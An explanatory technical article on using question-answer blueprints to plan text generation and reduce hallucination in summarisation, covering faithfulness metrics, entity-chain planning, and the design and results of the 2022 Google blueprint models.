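# Question-answer blueprints for reducing hallucination in generated text

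## What a question-answer blueprint is and how hallucination is measured

A question-answer blueprint is an ordered list of questions, usually with short answers, that a language model writes first and then uses as a plan for its text. Researchers have tried blueprints mainly in summarisation and in long answers to questions, where the model should write only what its source documents support. Models often add names, dates or events that are not in the documents. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, built the first full system that plans this way, partly in the hope that a model will invent less if it first decides what to answer.

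A small case, with the source condensed:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Zac Goldsmith took 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary for the Conservative nomination. The main rival in the race for mayor of London is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. Boris Johnson, the current mayor, steps down next year. |
| Blueprint | Who won the Conservative primary? Zac Goldsmith. Which election comes next? The London mayoral election. |
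| Text | Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election. |

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used the article to test summarisers, one of which produced the final sentence without a plan. The two questions are invented to show what a blueprint for that sentence could look like.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

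In conditional generation, a model receives an input, such as a document, a dialogue or a table, and produces a text about it. Invention is usually a fault in this kind of task, though it is wanted in open-ended generation such as story writing.

A text is faithful, or factually consistent, to the degree that its source supports its statements. A statement is factual if it is true, whether or not the source supports it. A hallucination is a generated statement that the source does not support or, if there is no source, one that is false.

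The Goldsmith article shows how a detail in a summary can be factual but unfaithful. The article never gives the year of the election, but one of the models that Maynez and colleagues tested wrote "2016". So did the journalist who wrote the reference summary, the human-written text with which researchers compare a model's output. The year is correct, so it is factual, but it is unfaithful because nobody could confirm it from the article. Material from outside the source, like this, is called an extrinsic hallucination. A different model called Sadiq Khan the former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the mayor's office, but the model combined them incorrectly, which is called an intrinsic hallucination.

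For 500 BBC articles, annotators marked the unsupported words in summaries written by four models and by the journalists themselves. Between 73% and 79% of the models' summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators of that summary marked as hallucinated. So did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, because these are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article leaves out. The models are several generations old, so their rates don't show how often current systems hallucinate. The journalists' rate matters more here because researchers usually derive training blueprints from reference summaries. A model that learns to plan from such references also learns to plan content that is not in the source.

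It is debatable whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept one if it makes the summary better, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also acknowledges that correct outside facts could improve a summary. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, though, more than 90% of the best model's hallucinations were false.

### Where the idea comes from

Text generation systems planned their output long before they used neural networks. Reiter, in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, described three jobs that almost every applied system of the mid-1990s performed: deciding what to communicate and in what structure, dividing it among sentences, and producing grammatical sentences. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the first job as the choice of "what to say". Most neural systems later merged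 all three jobs into a single network that turned data into text. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) restored a separate planning step within a neural model, and the resulting texts contained more of the relevant facts, in a better order.

*Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) went further and did the planning without a neural network. Its input was a short list of facts, for example that John was born in London and that John works for IBM. A program listed every way of ordering these facts and dividing them into sentences, scored the options and picked one. A neural translation model then turned the plan into prose. Each input fact appears in the plan exactly once, so the plan cannot contain an invented fact, and human judges found the resulting texts more reliable. The method needs a source that is already a short list of facts (at most seven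 in their data), because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with each added fact. A news article is not such a list, so a trained model has to produce the plan, which is then no longer guaranteed to be free of invented facts.

The question form comes from linguistics. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) treats conversation as a shared inquiry into how things are. A question sets up alternatives, and an assertion rules some of them out. If Mary could have invited Alice, Grace, both or neither, "Who did Mary invite?" leaves four possibilities open, and "Mary invited Alice" removes two of them. Speakers pursue large questions by answering smaller ones. The question that an assertion addresses is called the "question under discussion", and it is usually not asked aloud.

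Riester's *Constructing QUD trees* applies this to continuous text by writing an implicit question above every assertion. "Max had a lovely evening" raises the question of what Max did, which "He had a great meal" and "He won a dancing competition" both answer. The meal raises a further question, what Max ate, and the answers are salmon and cheese. The text becomes a tree of questions with its sentences as the answers. A blueprint is roughly such a tree, flattened into a list and written before the text.

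The resemblance is loose, as Narayan and colleagues acknowledge for their own system. Riester's rules allow an implicit question to contain only material that the text has already introduced, but blueprint questions regularly introduce new material. For example, Narayan and colleagues' blueprint for a text about the Shelby Mustang includes the question "In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced?" This question presupposes that a fifth generation exists, so errors can occur in questions as well as in answers. Recovering the implicit questions is also hard for people, and a text seldom has a single correct blueprint. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (Fu, 2025) reports that two trained annotators who applied Riester's method to an interview reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

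### Entity chains

The direct predecessor of the blueprint was a plan made only of names, dates and numbers. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) extracted these entities in order from each reference summary and placed them as a chain in front of the summary. They trained a model, called FROST, to write both the chain and the summary. For a two-sentence summary about the film *Frozen*, the chain is "Frozen, Disney" for the first sentence and "Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa" for the second.

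The entities in FROST's summaries were closer to those in the reference summaries than the entities chosen by an otherwise similar model without a plan, but planning alone did not make the summaries more faithful. The model learns to plan from the reference summaries, so when those contain unsupported entities, it learns to plan unsupported entities too. Two interventions helped, and both were easy because the plan is a chain of entities. The first filtered the training data, keeping only the 62,700 of 204,000 examples in which every entity in the reference summary occurs in the source. The second removed any entity missing from the source from the model's own chain before the model wrote the summary.

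The table shows average human grades for faithfulness, from 1 to 5, on 50 BBC articles in each group. Entity precision, in brackets, is the share of a summary's entities that occur in the source. An article is "easier" if its reference summary uses only entities from the article.

| System | Easier articles | Harder articles |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 4.20 (0.800) | 3.15 (0.361) |
| No plan, filtered training data | 4.39 (0.887) | 3.37 (0.501) |
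| FROST | 4.13 (0.751) | 3.31 (0.357) |
| FROST, unsupported entities deleted | 4.09 (0.943) | 3.53 (0.746) |
| FROST, filtered training data | 4.19 (0.806) | 3.55 (0.491) |
| FROST, both | 4.41 (0.943) | 3.85 (0.826) |

On the easier articles, the human grades did not differ significantly, and the unfiltered model's grade was slightly lower when entities were deleted from its plans. On the harder articles, FROST with both interventions was significantly better than either model without a plan, but plain FROST was not. So the plan was useful because someone could inspect and correct it before the model wrote the summary.

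In one example of this correction, FROST planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" for an article about a football transfer and wrote that Walsall had signed Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The player's name is Luke Leahy. The contract length matched the reference summary but was not in the article. Deleting "Liam" and "two" from the chain removed both details from the output, but the model then wrote that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", which was not in the chain.

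Correct entities do not guarantee a faithful summary, as *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) cautions. The entity chain "Sadiq Khan, London" passes every check against the Goldsmith article, but a model can still use it to write that Khan is a former mayor. A question-answer pair states the relation between the entities, so a checker can compare "Who is the former mayor of London? Sadiq Khan" with the source and reject it.

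### The two links

Write d for the source, b for the blueprint and s for the text. A model that writes the blueprint first and then the text assigns the pair the probability

p(b, s | d) = p(b | d) · p(s | b, d)

The first factor is the probability of the blueprint given the source, and the second is the probability of the text given the source and the blueprint. This is the chain rule, which holds for any b and s, so it is not by itself a reason to expect a more faithful text. Standard training raises both factors on the reference examples, so if the reference contains "2016", training rewards a blueprint that contains "2016".

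The second factor depends on the source d as well as the blueprint b. Narayan and colleagues considered the simpler p(s | b), where the model writes from the blueprint alone, but rejected it because the blueprint would have to be accurate and complete, and every mistake in it would pass into the text. Including the source lets the model fill gaps in the blueprint, but also lets it add content found in neither.

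Now divide the claims in a finished text into those that come from the blueprint and those that the model added while writing. Let w be the share that comes from the blueprint, u the share of these that the source supports, and v the share of the added claims that the source supports. Then

faithfulness = w·u + (1 − w)·v

Any gain from the blueprint depends on the source supporting the plan (a high u) and the text following the plan (a high w). Raising w changes faithfulness in proportion to u − v, so following the plan more closely increases faithfulness only when planned claims are better supported than improvised ones, and reduces it when they are worse supported.

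Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blueprint has ten question-answer pairs and the source supports seven of them. Ten of the text's twelve claims restate these pairs, and the other two are additions, one of them supported. The text follows its plan perfectly, but the source supports only 8 of its 12 claims, or 67%. A model without a plan that got 9 of 12 claims right would be more faithful, at 75%. If someone removed the three unsupported pairs beforehand, and the model followed the remaining seven and made the same two additions, the text would be shorter and the source would support 8 of its 9 claims, or 89%.

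Real systems can follow a plan closely and still make claims that the source doesn't support. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (Grenander, Varia and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system's summaries included 97.78% of the points in their plans, while the source supported 71.26% of the summaries' claims.

Researchers call the first of those figures grounding in the plan. Grenander and colleagues counted it by hand. Narayan and colleagues automated it with a question-answering model that answers each blueprint question from the finished text. The score is the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer in the blueprint. Both versions measure how much of the plan is in the text, but not w, how much of the text is in the plan. A text can therefore get a perfect grounding score and still contain any number of additions.

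### How the measures work

ROUGE, the oldest measure in common use here, counts the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "Goldsmith won the primary" and the output is "Goldsmith lost the primary", three of the four words match, so ROUGE-1, the single-word version, is 0.75. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, of which one in three matches. Neither calculation uses the source. For the Goldsmith article, a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was elected mayor scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. The sentence in the opening example scored higher, at 66.7, but two of the other three models' summaries scored lower. Across their human evaluation, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be the same ranking and 0 no relation.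 Researchers in this area use ROUGE to detect systems that become more faithful by producing useless summaries.

Entailment scores compare the generated text with its source. They use a classifier trained on pairs of passages to estimate the probability that one passage follows from the other. Narayan and colleagues gave the classifier the source and one sentence of the text at a time, and their score is the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. If the source was too long for the classifier, they split it and kept the best result for each sentence. AlignScore also splits the source, into pieces of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), but it averages the best scores instead of applying a threshold. SummaC makes a finer comparison by scoring sentences of the summary against individual sentences of the source and then combining the results.

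Maynez and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.431 between an early entailment score and human judgements, the best of the measures they tried. Narayan and colleagues measured 0.774 with a much larger classifier and different summaries. Entailment scores still have weaknesses. Copying the first sentence of the source gets a perfect score. A claim whose support is split between pieces of the source may fail, even though the whole source supports it. A long sentence with five facts counts the same as a short one with a single fact. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), who want summaries for lay readers to include helpful explanations, warn in *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* that automatic measures often class these as hallucinations. Entailment was also a poor guide on the easier articles in the FROST study. The system with the highest human grade there, 4.41, had an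 entailment score of 0.533, while the model without a plan had a higher entailment score, 0.613, but a lower human grade, 4.20.

Question-based scores such as QAFactEval use software to generate questions from the finished text, answer them once from the text and once from the source, and compare the answers. They can catch an error only if a question targets it. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one summary claimed that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question asked what type of mine had collapsed, and the source also gave the answer "coal", so the score missed the error. The early question-based score in that study had a correlation of only 0.044 with human judgements. That figure does not apply to QAFactEval, which is a later and improved design, but QAFactEval still depends on the choice of questions. A blueprint model is trained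 to write texts from short questions and answers, so it may produce sentences that are easier to generate questions from and check, and some of its gain on such a measure could come from that.

Some newer measures use a large language model as the judge. In G-Eval, the model grades the text on a scale against a written criterion. FineSurE is more structured. As Grenander and colleagues describe it, a language model extracts key facts from the generated and reference summaries and aligns them, and the score depends on how many facts it finds supported. Such a judge can handle paraphrase and evidence scattered over a long source. But it can also misread the source, as a summariser does, and Grenander and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models favoured their own outputs. This bias matters whenever the same model writes and grades the plans or summaries.

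The most direct method is to break the text into single claims and have a person check each one against the source. Grenander and colleagues define a claim as a minimal fact that makes sense out of context, and report the share of claims that the story supports. This is slow for long sources, and two of the researchers did it themselves for five stories. A sample of that size can reveal a large effect but can't rule out a small one. Human evaluation results from different studies are also not interchangeable, because researchers count different units. Maynez and colleagues counted a whole summary as hallucinated if it contained even one word that all three annotators had marked. A summary with one unsupported claim out of twenty could fail that test and still be 95% faithful by a count of claims.

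## How the 2022 Google blueprint models were built

Summarisation datasets pair each source with a summary but contain no blueprints. One of the three datasets that Narayan and colleagues used has 165,000 training examples, far too many to write blueprints for by hand. The researchers therefore used software to turn each reference summary into a list of questions that it answers. Once trained, the model generates a blueprint from the source and then writes the summary.

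### Writing the questions

First, a text-analysis program called spaCy marks the named entities and simple noun phrases in the reference summary as candidate answers. A language model then takes the summary and one candidate at a time and writes a question that the candidate answers. For "coffee is very acidic" and the candidate "coffee", the question could be "What is very acidic?" Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Q²*, which uses the method to measure whether a chatbot's replies agree with their source.

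Narayan and colleagues built their question writer from T5-11B, a general text model with 11 billion parameters, as *TRUE* (2022) had done in a larger version of *Q²*. They trained it further on SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions and answers by human annotators. They gave the model a passage and an answer and trained it to produce the question, whereas models trained on SQuAD usually learn to answer the question.

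SQuAD-style questions tend to be narrow. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) compared question-generation models trained on SQuAD and on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. For the same passage, the Natural Questions model generated a question about the population of Chicago in 1857, while the SQuAD model generated one about the weight of a hotel. A later blueprint paper, *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024), used both collections to get a mix of general and specific questions.

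### From eighteen pairs to four

The question generator produces far more question-answer pairs than a plan needs, so three filters reduce the number. Narayan and colleagues demonstrate the filters on a 57-word summary about the Shelby Mustang, a high-performance version of the Ford Mustang. Shelby American built the car from 1965 to 1968, and Ford built it from 1969 to 1970. Ford revived the Shelby name for a new model after the fifth-generation Mustang came out in 2005. The question generator produced 18 pairs from this summary.

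The round-trip check comes first. A question-answering model reads the summary and the question, without the proposed answer, and the pair stays only if the model gives the same answer. Two pairs fail, one because it gives 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the car. That was Ford's last year, and the correct answer is 1968. The other pair asks which event in 2005 led to the car's revival and answers only "the introduction", when the full answer is the introduction of the fifth-generation Ford Mustang.

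An inexact match seems to be enough. The question "What generation of Mustang was introduced in 2005?" occurs twice, once with the answer "the fifth generation" and once with "fifth", and both pairs pass. *TRUE* used a threshold of 0.54 on a word-overlap score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. With articles removed, "fifth" and "fifth generation" score 2/3, or 0.67, while "introduction" and "introduction of fifth generation Ford Mustang" score 2/7, or 0.29. A similar threshold would explain why "fifth" passes and "introduction" fails.

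Alberti and colleagues invented the round-trip check to clean up artificial training data for question-answering models. In a sample they inspected by hand, 39% of the 46 examples that passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed, so most of the examples that passed were still wrong. T5-11B is much larger than the models of 2019, and its questions are probably better.

A more serious limitation for hallucination is that the check uses only the summary, not the source. In *Q²*, Honovich and colleagues used the round trip as a first step, then answered each surviving question from the source. For one chatbot, the source had no answer to 55% of the questions from replies that people had judged inconsistent, compared with 15% of those from replies judged consistent. Narayan and colleagues' annotation procedure does not check the questions against the source, so a question about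 an unsupported detail, like the "2016" in the Goldsmith example, can pass every filter.

The second filter, called rheme, works on propositions, which are pieces of a sentence that ideally hold one claim each. A simple program creates them by cutting the text at punctuation and at words such as "and", "which" and "at". Within each proposition, the filter keeps the question-answer pair whose answer is furthest to the right, and if several answers end at the same point, it keeps the longest. This rule is based on the idea from linguistics that sentences usually start with what the reader already knows (the theme) and end with what is new (the rheme), so a question about the end of a proposition is more likely to be about new information.

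| Proposition, in short | Pairs generated | Pair left after round trip and rheme | After coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a variant of the Ford Mustang | 7 | The Shelby Mustang is a high performance variant of what? The Ford Mustang | Dropped |
| Shelby American built it | 1 | Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968? Shelby American | Dropped |
| From 1965 to 1968 | 1 | During what years was the Shelby Mustang built by Shelby American? 1965 to 1968 | Kept |
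| Ford built it from 1969 to 1970 | 3 | Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970? Ford | Kept |
| The fifth generation came out in 2005 | 4 | In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced? 2005 | Kept |
| The name returned on a new model | 2 | What was the Shelby Mustang revived as? A new high-performance model | Kept |

The rheme step reduces the 16 remaining pairs to six. "What is a Shelby Mustang?" fails because its answer, "a high performance variant", comes before "the Ford Mustang" in the sentence. Three pairs have answers that end with that "Mustang", and "the Ford Mustang" is the longest of these answers. A question about the year Ford took over production fails because "1969" comes before "Ford".

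The third filter, coverage, removes repetition. It puts all the words of the summary in a bag and picks the question-answer pair that shares the most words with the bag. It then removes those words and repeats until the bag is empty or no pair shares a word with it. This filter drops "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968?", which has almost the same content as the question about the years. It also drops the question about what the car is a variant of, though the published rule should have kept it, because the word "variant" is in the summary and in none of the other five pairs. The program may have stopped earlier or ignored some words.

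Finally, the software sorts the four surviving pairs by the position of their answers in the summary. The resulting blueprint has no question covering the summary's opening claim, that the Shelby Mustang is a variant of the Ford Mustang, or its closing claim, that Ford designed and built the new model. This means w in the faithfulness formula above is below 1 for this training example. Examples like this probably teach the model that it can include claims in its output that the plan doesn't cover, whether or not they are supported.

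### What each model writes, and in what order

Narayan and colleagues trained all their blueprint models from the 3-billion-parameter version of LongT5, a model for long inputs. Its encoder reads the source, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the source and on everything the decoder has already written, so a plan in the output can guide the summary by influencing every later word. The plan and summary together can be at most 512 tokens long.

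The overhead depends on the dataset. AQuaMuSe uses Google queries as questions, web pages as sources and Wikipedia passages as answers. In WikiCatSum, the model uses a collection of web pages to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article about a film, company or animal. SummScreen-FD pairs transcripts of television episodes with summaries written by fans. The table gives averages per example.

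| Dataset | Words in reference summary | Question-answer pairs | Words with blueprint added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 114 | 8.2 | 273 | 139% |
| WikiCatSum | 116 | 9.6 | 291 | 152% |
| SummScreen-FD | 127 | 28.1 | 598 | 372% |

The SummScreen summaries are only slightly longer than the others, but they contain far more propositions, and rheme can keep one question-answer pair for each. At about 17 words per pair, the average SummScreen blueprint has 471 words. A word often takes more than one token, so the blueprint alone can fill most or all of the 512 tokens.

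The input has a limit too, of 4,096 tokens. Sources average about 13,000 words in AQuaMuSe, 7,500 in WikiCatSum and 8,100 in SummScreen, so the model reads at most about a third of an average AQuaMuSe source and little more than half of an average source in the other two. The people who wrote the summaries had no such limit, so some training blueprints may contain questions whose answers are in the part of the source that the model doesn't read, which would also train it to guess.

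The four designs divide the writing differently. In the table, d is the source, b the blueprint, s the summary, a the blueprint's answers and q its questions.

| Model | Order of writing | What the summary depends on | Average output length on SummScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | b, then s | d and all of b | 598 words |
| Multi-task | a, then s; in a separate run, q | d and a | 127 words plus the answers |
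| Iterative | b for one sentence, then that sentence, and so on | d, earlier sentences and the current b | About 216 words at the last sentence |
| Two-stage | b from one model, s from another | d and all of b | 471 words, then 127 |

In the end-to-end model, the decoder writes the marker "Plan:", all the answer-question pairs, the marker "Summary:" and then the summary. Because the whole plan comes before the summary, the model can set the summary's content and order in advance. It also generates the most text in one pass, with the summary last. Narayan and colleagues observe that its summaries are shorter, and that after a large blueprint there is "no more room to decode the summary".

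**Multi-task.** This model saves space by leaving the questions out of the plan. The researchers trained a single network on two tasks, drawing examples from each with equal probability. In one task the model writes the answers and then the summary, and in the other it writes the answers and then the questions. The probabilities are

p(a, s | d) = p(a | d) · p(s | a, d)

p(a, q | d) = p(a | d) · p(q | a, d)

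To summarise a new document, the multi-task model first writes the answers and the summary. A second run starts from the same answers and adds the questions to complete the blueprint. The summary is already finished by then, so the questions did not guide it, though a reader who sees them next to it could easily think they did. Because the only plan for the summary is a list of answers, the model closely resembles FROST, which plans with entity chains. It also loses the advantage of question-answer pairs over such chains, since the plan has no questions to show how the answers are related.

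**Iterative.** This model plans one sentence, writes it and then plans the next. If s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences so far, and bᵢ₊₁ is the blueprint for the next one, each step has the probability

p(bᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁ | d, s₁…sᵢ) = p(bᵢ₊₁ | d, s₁…sᵢ) · p(sᵢ₊₁ | d, s₁…sᵢ, bᵢ₊₁)

The decoder keeps earlier sentences but drops earlier question-answer pairs. The model therefore has to hold only the text so far and the plan for one sentence, which total about 216 words at the end of an average SummScreen summary. But it has to run once for every sentence and once more to signal that the text is complete. It also has no overall plan, so it cannot save a fact for a later sentence. Any false sentence it writes becomes part of the context for the next plan.

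When training the iterative model, Narayan and colleagues scored it only on the new plan and the new sentence in each example. A summary with five sentences becomes six training examples, one for each sentence and one for the end signal, and the first sentence appears in the context of all the later examples. If the model also had to learn to predict that context, it would get far more practice on opening sentences than on closing ones.

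For comparison, the researchers also trained a **two-stage** design, in which one model writes the blueprint from the source and another writes the summary from the source and the blueprint. Its blueprints and summaries both scored significantly lower on ROUGE than those of the other three designs. Narayan and colleagues think the first model writes poor blueprints because it has to predict them from the source alone, without also learning to write summaries, and that these blueprints then make the summaries worse.

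This can only be part of the explanation, because the end-to-end model also has only the source when it starts its plan. Both designs also divide the probability in the same way, into p(b | d) and p(s | b, d). But the end-to-end model is trained to produce both plan and summary with the same parameters, so practice at writing summaries can improve its planning. The first model in the two-stage pipeline learns only from lists of questions and answers, which look very different from the ordinary text LongT5 was pretrained on. The result is therefore evidence for training the two tasks together, not against planning before writing.

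### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Narayan and colleagues tested the annotation procedure by changing one part at a time and retraining the end-to-end model on AQuaMuSe. They report similar trends on the other two datasets. They scored the summaries with a version of ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They also used ROUGE to choose which training checkpoint of each model to keep. The final procedure is therefore the one that produced the summaries most like the references, and these tests give no direct evidence about which filter reduces hallucination.

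| Blueprint used in training | Summary ROUGE | Blueprint ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, answer before question | 50.86 | 39.95 |
| Question before answer | 48.75 | 39.06 |
| Random order of pairs | 50.79 | 36.08 |
| No rheme filter | 47.16 | 40.70 |
| No coverage filter | 47.02 | 41.37 |
| Neither rheme nor coverage | 18.05 | 42.54 |

Putting the answer before its question improves the summary's score by about two points. Narayan and colleagues call the opposite order more natural and give no reason for the result. One possible reason is that the training questions were generated from answers. Once the model has written "1965 to 1968", only a few questions fit. If it writes the question first, it may produce one it has no answer to.

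If this is right, the model picks a name, date or phrase and then writes a question to fit it, much as FROST picks entities, rather than really questioning the source. Newer methods that prompt a large language model can separate asking from answering. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), the model writes its questions first and answers them from the document in a separate step, with no training blueprints. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) deleted the answers from the Google training blueprints to build a version in which users can type their own questions.

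Shuffling the question-answer pairs lowers the blueprint score by almost four points but hardly changes the summary score. The drop is unsurprising because no model can predict a random order and this kind of ROUGE penalises differences in order. The stable summary score suggests that the end-to-end model uses its plan mainly to choose content and can order that content sensibly without the plan's guidance. This may be easy on AQuaMuSe because the reference answers copy much of their wording from the source web pages, which contain 69% of the answers' four-word sequences.

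Removing either the rheme or the coverage filter lowers the summary score by three to four points, but removing both lowers it far more, most likely because the plan becomes too long. In the Mustang example, 16 pairs would remain instead of four. If the plans for other AQuaMuSe summaries grew in the same proportion, the average would rise from about eight pairs to 33. At 19 words per pair, that is more than 600 words, and the decoder would run out of tokens before it reached the summary. The blueprint score is the highest in the table, which fits this explanation because the model can still write the long plan. When only one filter is removed, the other still shortens the plan enough to leave room for the summary.

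## What the Google models did to hallucination

Narayan and colleagues compared the blueprint models with a baseline, the same 3-billion-parameter LongT5 trained to summarize without plans. Every model had 50,000 training steps and the same limits on input and output length, so differences in the results should come from the plans. The baseline was strong for 2022, with the best ROUGE scores published until then on AQuaMuSe and SummScreen-FD. It is far weaker than current models, so the results show what blueprints did for models of that period, and the hallucination rates don't apply to newer ones.

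The three datasets differ in how well a model can do by copying. The table shows how much of the wording in the reference summaries does not appear in the sources.

| Dataset | Average source | New words | New word pairs | New four-word sequences | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 6 web pages | 2% | 13% | 31% | 849 |
| WikiCatSum | 136 short web texts | 13% | 54% | 86% | 9,166 |
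| SummScreen-FD | 1 television transcript | 17% | 66% | 98% | 337 |

A model can assemble most of an AQuaMuSe answer from phrases on the source web pages, and a copied sentence is usually faithful. For WikiCatSum it has to combine facts from many short texts. For SummScreen it has to turn dialogue into narration, and the characters often only hint at the events that belong in the summary.

### Entailment scores

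The scores below are the percentage of a summary's sentences that the entailment classifier labeled as following from the source, averaged over the test examples.

| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan (baseline) | 82.52 | 56.11 | 8.40 |
| Two-stage | 61.40 | 49.68 | 1.24 |
| End-to-end | 83.64 | 60.56 | 8.53 |
| Multi-task | 83.37 | 52.09 | 9.57 |
| Iterative | 84.77 | 64.37 | 20.84 |

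The iterative model, which plans and writes one sentence at a time, has the highest score on every dataset. It beats the baseline by 2.3 points on AQuaMuSe, 8.3 on WikiCatSum and 12.4 on SummScreen, and all three differences are statistically significant. Its SummScreen score is two and a half times the baseline's, but the classifier still rejected about four in five sentences. The gains are more similar when measured by the share of sentences rejected, which was 13% lower than the baseline's on AQuaMuSe, 19% lower on WikiCatSum and 14% lower on SummScreen.

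For comparison, the researchers also trained the older T5, which read only 1,024 tokens of the source and wrote no plan. It scored 70.01 on AQuaMuSe, 46.21 on WikiCatSum and 0.78 on SummScreen. Switching from T5 to LongT5 added 12.5 points on AQuaMuSe and 9.9 on WikiCatSum, more than the best blueprint model added to LongT5's scores. The plan added more than the switch to LongT5 only on SummScreen.

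The end-to-end model gained 4.5 points on WikiCatSum, 1.1 on AQuaMuSe and almost nothing on SummScreen, where its long plans left little room for the summary. Two other measures help explain why the designs performed so differently. Grounding shows how well a summary answers the questions in its own blueprint, and blueprint ROUGE, in brackets, shows how closely that blueprint resembles the one derived from the reference summary.

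| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 64.22 (36.61) | 79.48 (24.27) | 54.22 (21.63) |
| End-to-end | 69.53 (54.16) | 82.88 (45.40) | 54.53 (34.49) |
| Multi-task | 52.01 (54.88) | 62.14 (46.95) | 21.15 (35.23) |
| Iterative | 69.37 (52.92) | 80.35 (46.35) | 70.83 (39.36) |

The two-stage model followed its plans almost as closely as the end-to-end model did (about equally on SummScreen), but its plans were much worse. In terms of the faithfulness formula above, a large share of its claims came from the blueprint, and the source probably supported too few of them. On AQuaMuSe, it did 21 points worse than the model without a plan, and worse even than T5. The second model in the pipeline had the source and could have corrected the plan, but it evidently did so too rarely. If it was trained on blueprints taken from the reference summaries, that training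 would have done little to teach it to correct a bad plan.

The multi-task model has the opposite problem. On AQuaMuSe and WikiCatSum its blueprints resemble the reference blueprints at least as closely as any other model's, and on SummScreen only the iterative model's come closer. But its summaries don't follow them well, because the model writes each summary from a list of answers without the questions. It may therefore connect the names and dates in the list wrongly. On WikiCatSum it scored four points below the baseline. On AQuaMuSe it can often copy a sentence that already connects them correctly, which may be why the same design did no harm there.

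Summaries of an episode of the crime series *CSI* show this kind of error. In the episode, a man with a severe eating disorder is found dead in a dumpster after eating at a restaurant called Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels. The multi-task model wrote that the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". The iterative model identified the restaurant correctly and added that the man "ate himself to death". The baseline's summary of the episode's other case, a double murder, named a husband and wife as the victims and then reported that the evidence points to the husband. The end-to-end model avoided such mistakes with three short sentences that give little of the plot.

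Learning to write questions seems to have helped the multi-task model, even though its plan does not include them. On the AQuaMuSe validation set, its summaries scored 51.40 on ROUGE, compared with 49.78 for a version trained only to write answers and summaries. Narayan and colleagues give no entailment score for that version, so the effect on hallucination is unknown.

The iterative model's advantage is harder to explain. On SummScreen it followed its plans far more closely than the other models, probably because it worked from only a few question-answer pairs for each sentence. But on WikiCatSum the end-to-end model followed its plans at least as closely and still scored 3.8 points lower on entailment. Something else must have contributed, possibly repetition. The iterative model's summary about the writer Abraham Verghese opens by stating that he was born in Ethiopia and ends with the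 sentence "The author is Ethiopian-born Verghese." The model doesn't keep its earlier question-answer pairs, so it can plan the same fact twice. The entailment score counts the fact each time, so repeating something true raises the average.

In the same summary, the model faithfully followed a false plan. One of the blueprint questions is "In what year did Cutting for Stone win the Man Booker Prize?", with the answer 2007, and the summary reports the win. Verghese's novel came out in 2009 and never won the prize. The false claim that it won was already in the question, so even perfect grounding in the plan could not have prevented the error.

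### What the gains cost in content

A model can become more faithful by leaving out whatever is difficult, so the entailment scores need to be read alongside measures of content. The table gives ROUGE scores for the summaries, with informativeness in brackets. The researchers calculated informativeness the same way as grounding, but with the questions and answers from the reference blueprint.

| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
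|---|---|---|---|
| No plan (baseline) | 61.43 (39.22) | 41.00 (22.97) | 31.22 (7.59) |
| Two-stage | 46.34 (24.10) | 37.84 (17.78) | 19.07 (2.70) |
| End-to-end | 58.96 (34.59) | 39.78 (19.22) | 28.22 (6.13) |
| Multi-task | 59.24 (37.87) | 42.34 (20.55) | 31.88 (7.06) |
| Iterative | 56.48 (36.04) | 39.53 (18.75) | 29.86 (7.55) |

On SummScreen, the iterative model's entailment score rose without a loss of informativeness, although all the models scored very low on informativeness there. Its entailment score also rose on the other two datasets, but its informativeness fell by 3.2 points on AQuaMuSe and by 4.2 on WikiCatSum, the latter nearly a fifth of the baseline's score. The multi-task model had the highest ROUGE scores of the blueprint models on all three datasets. On WikiCatSum it also beat the baseline on ROUGE, but it hallucinated more than the baseline according to the entailment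 measure.

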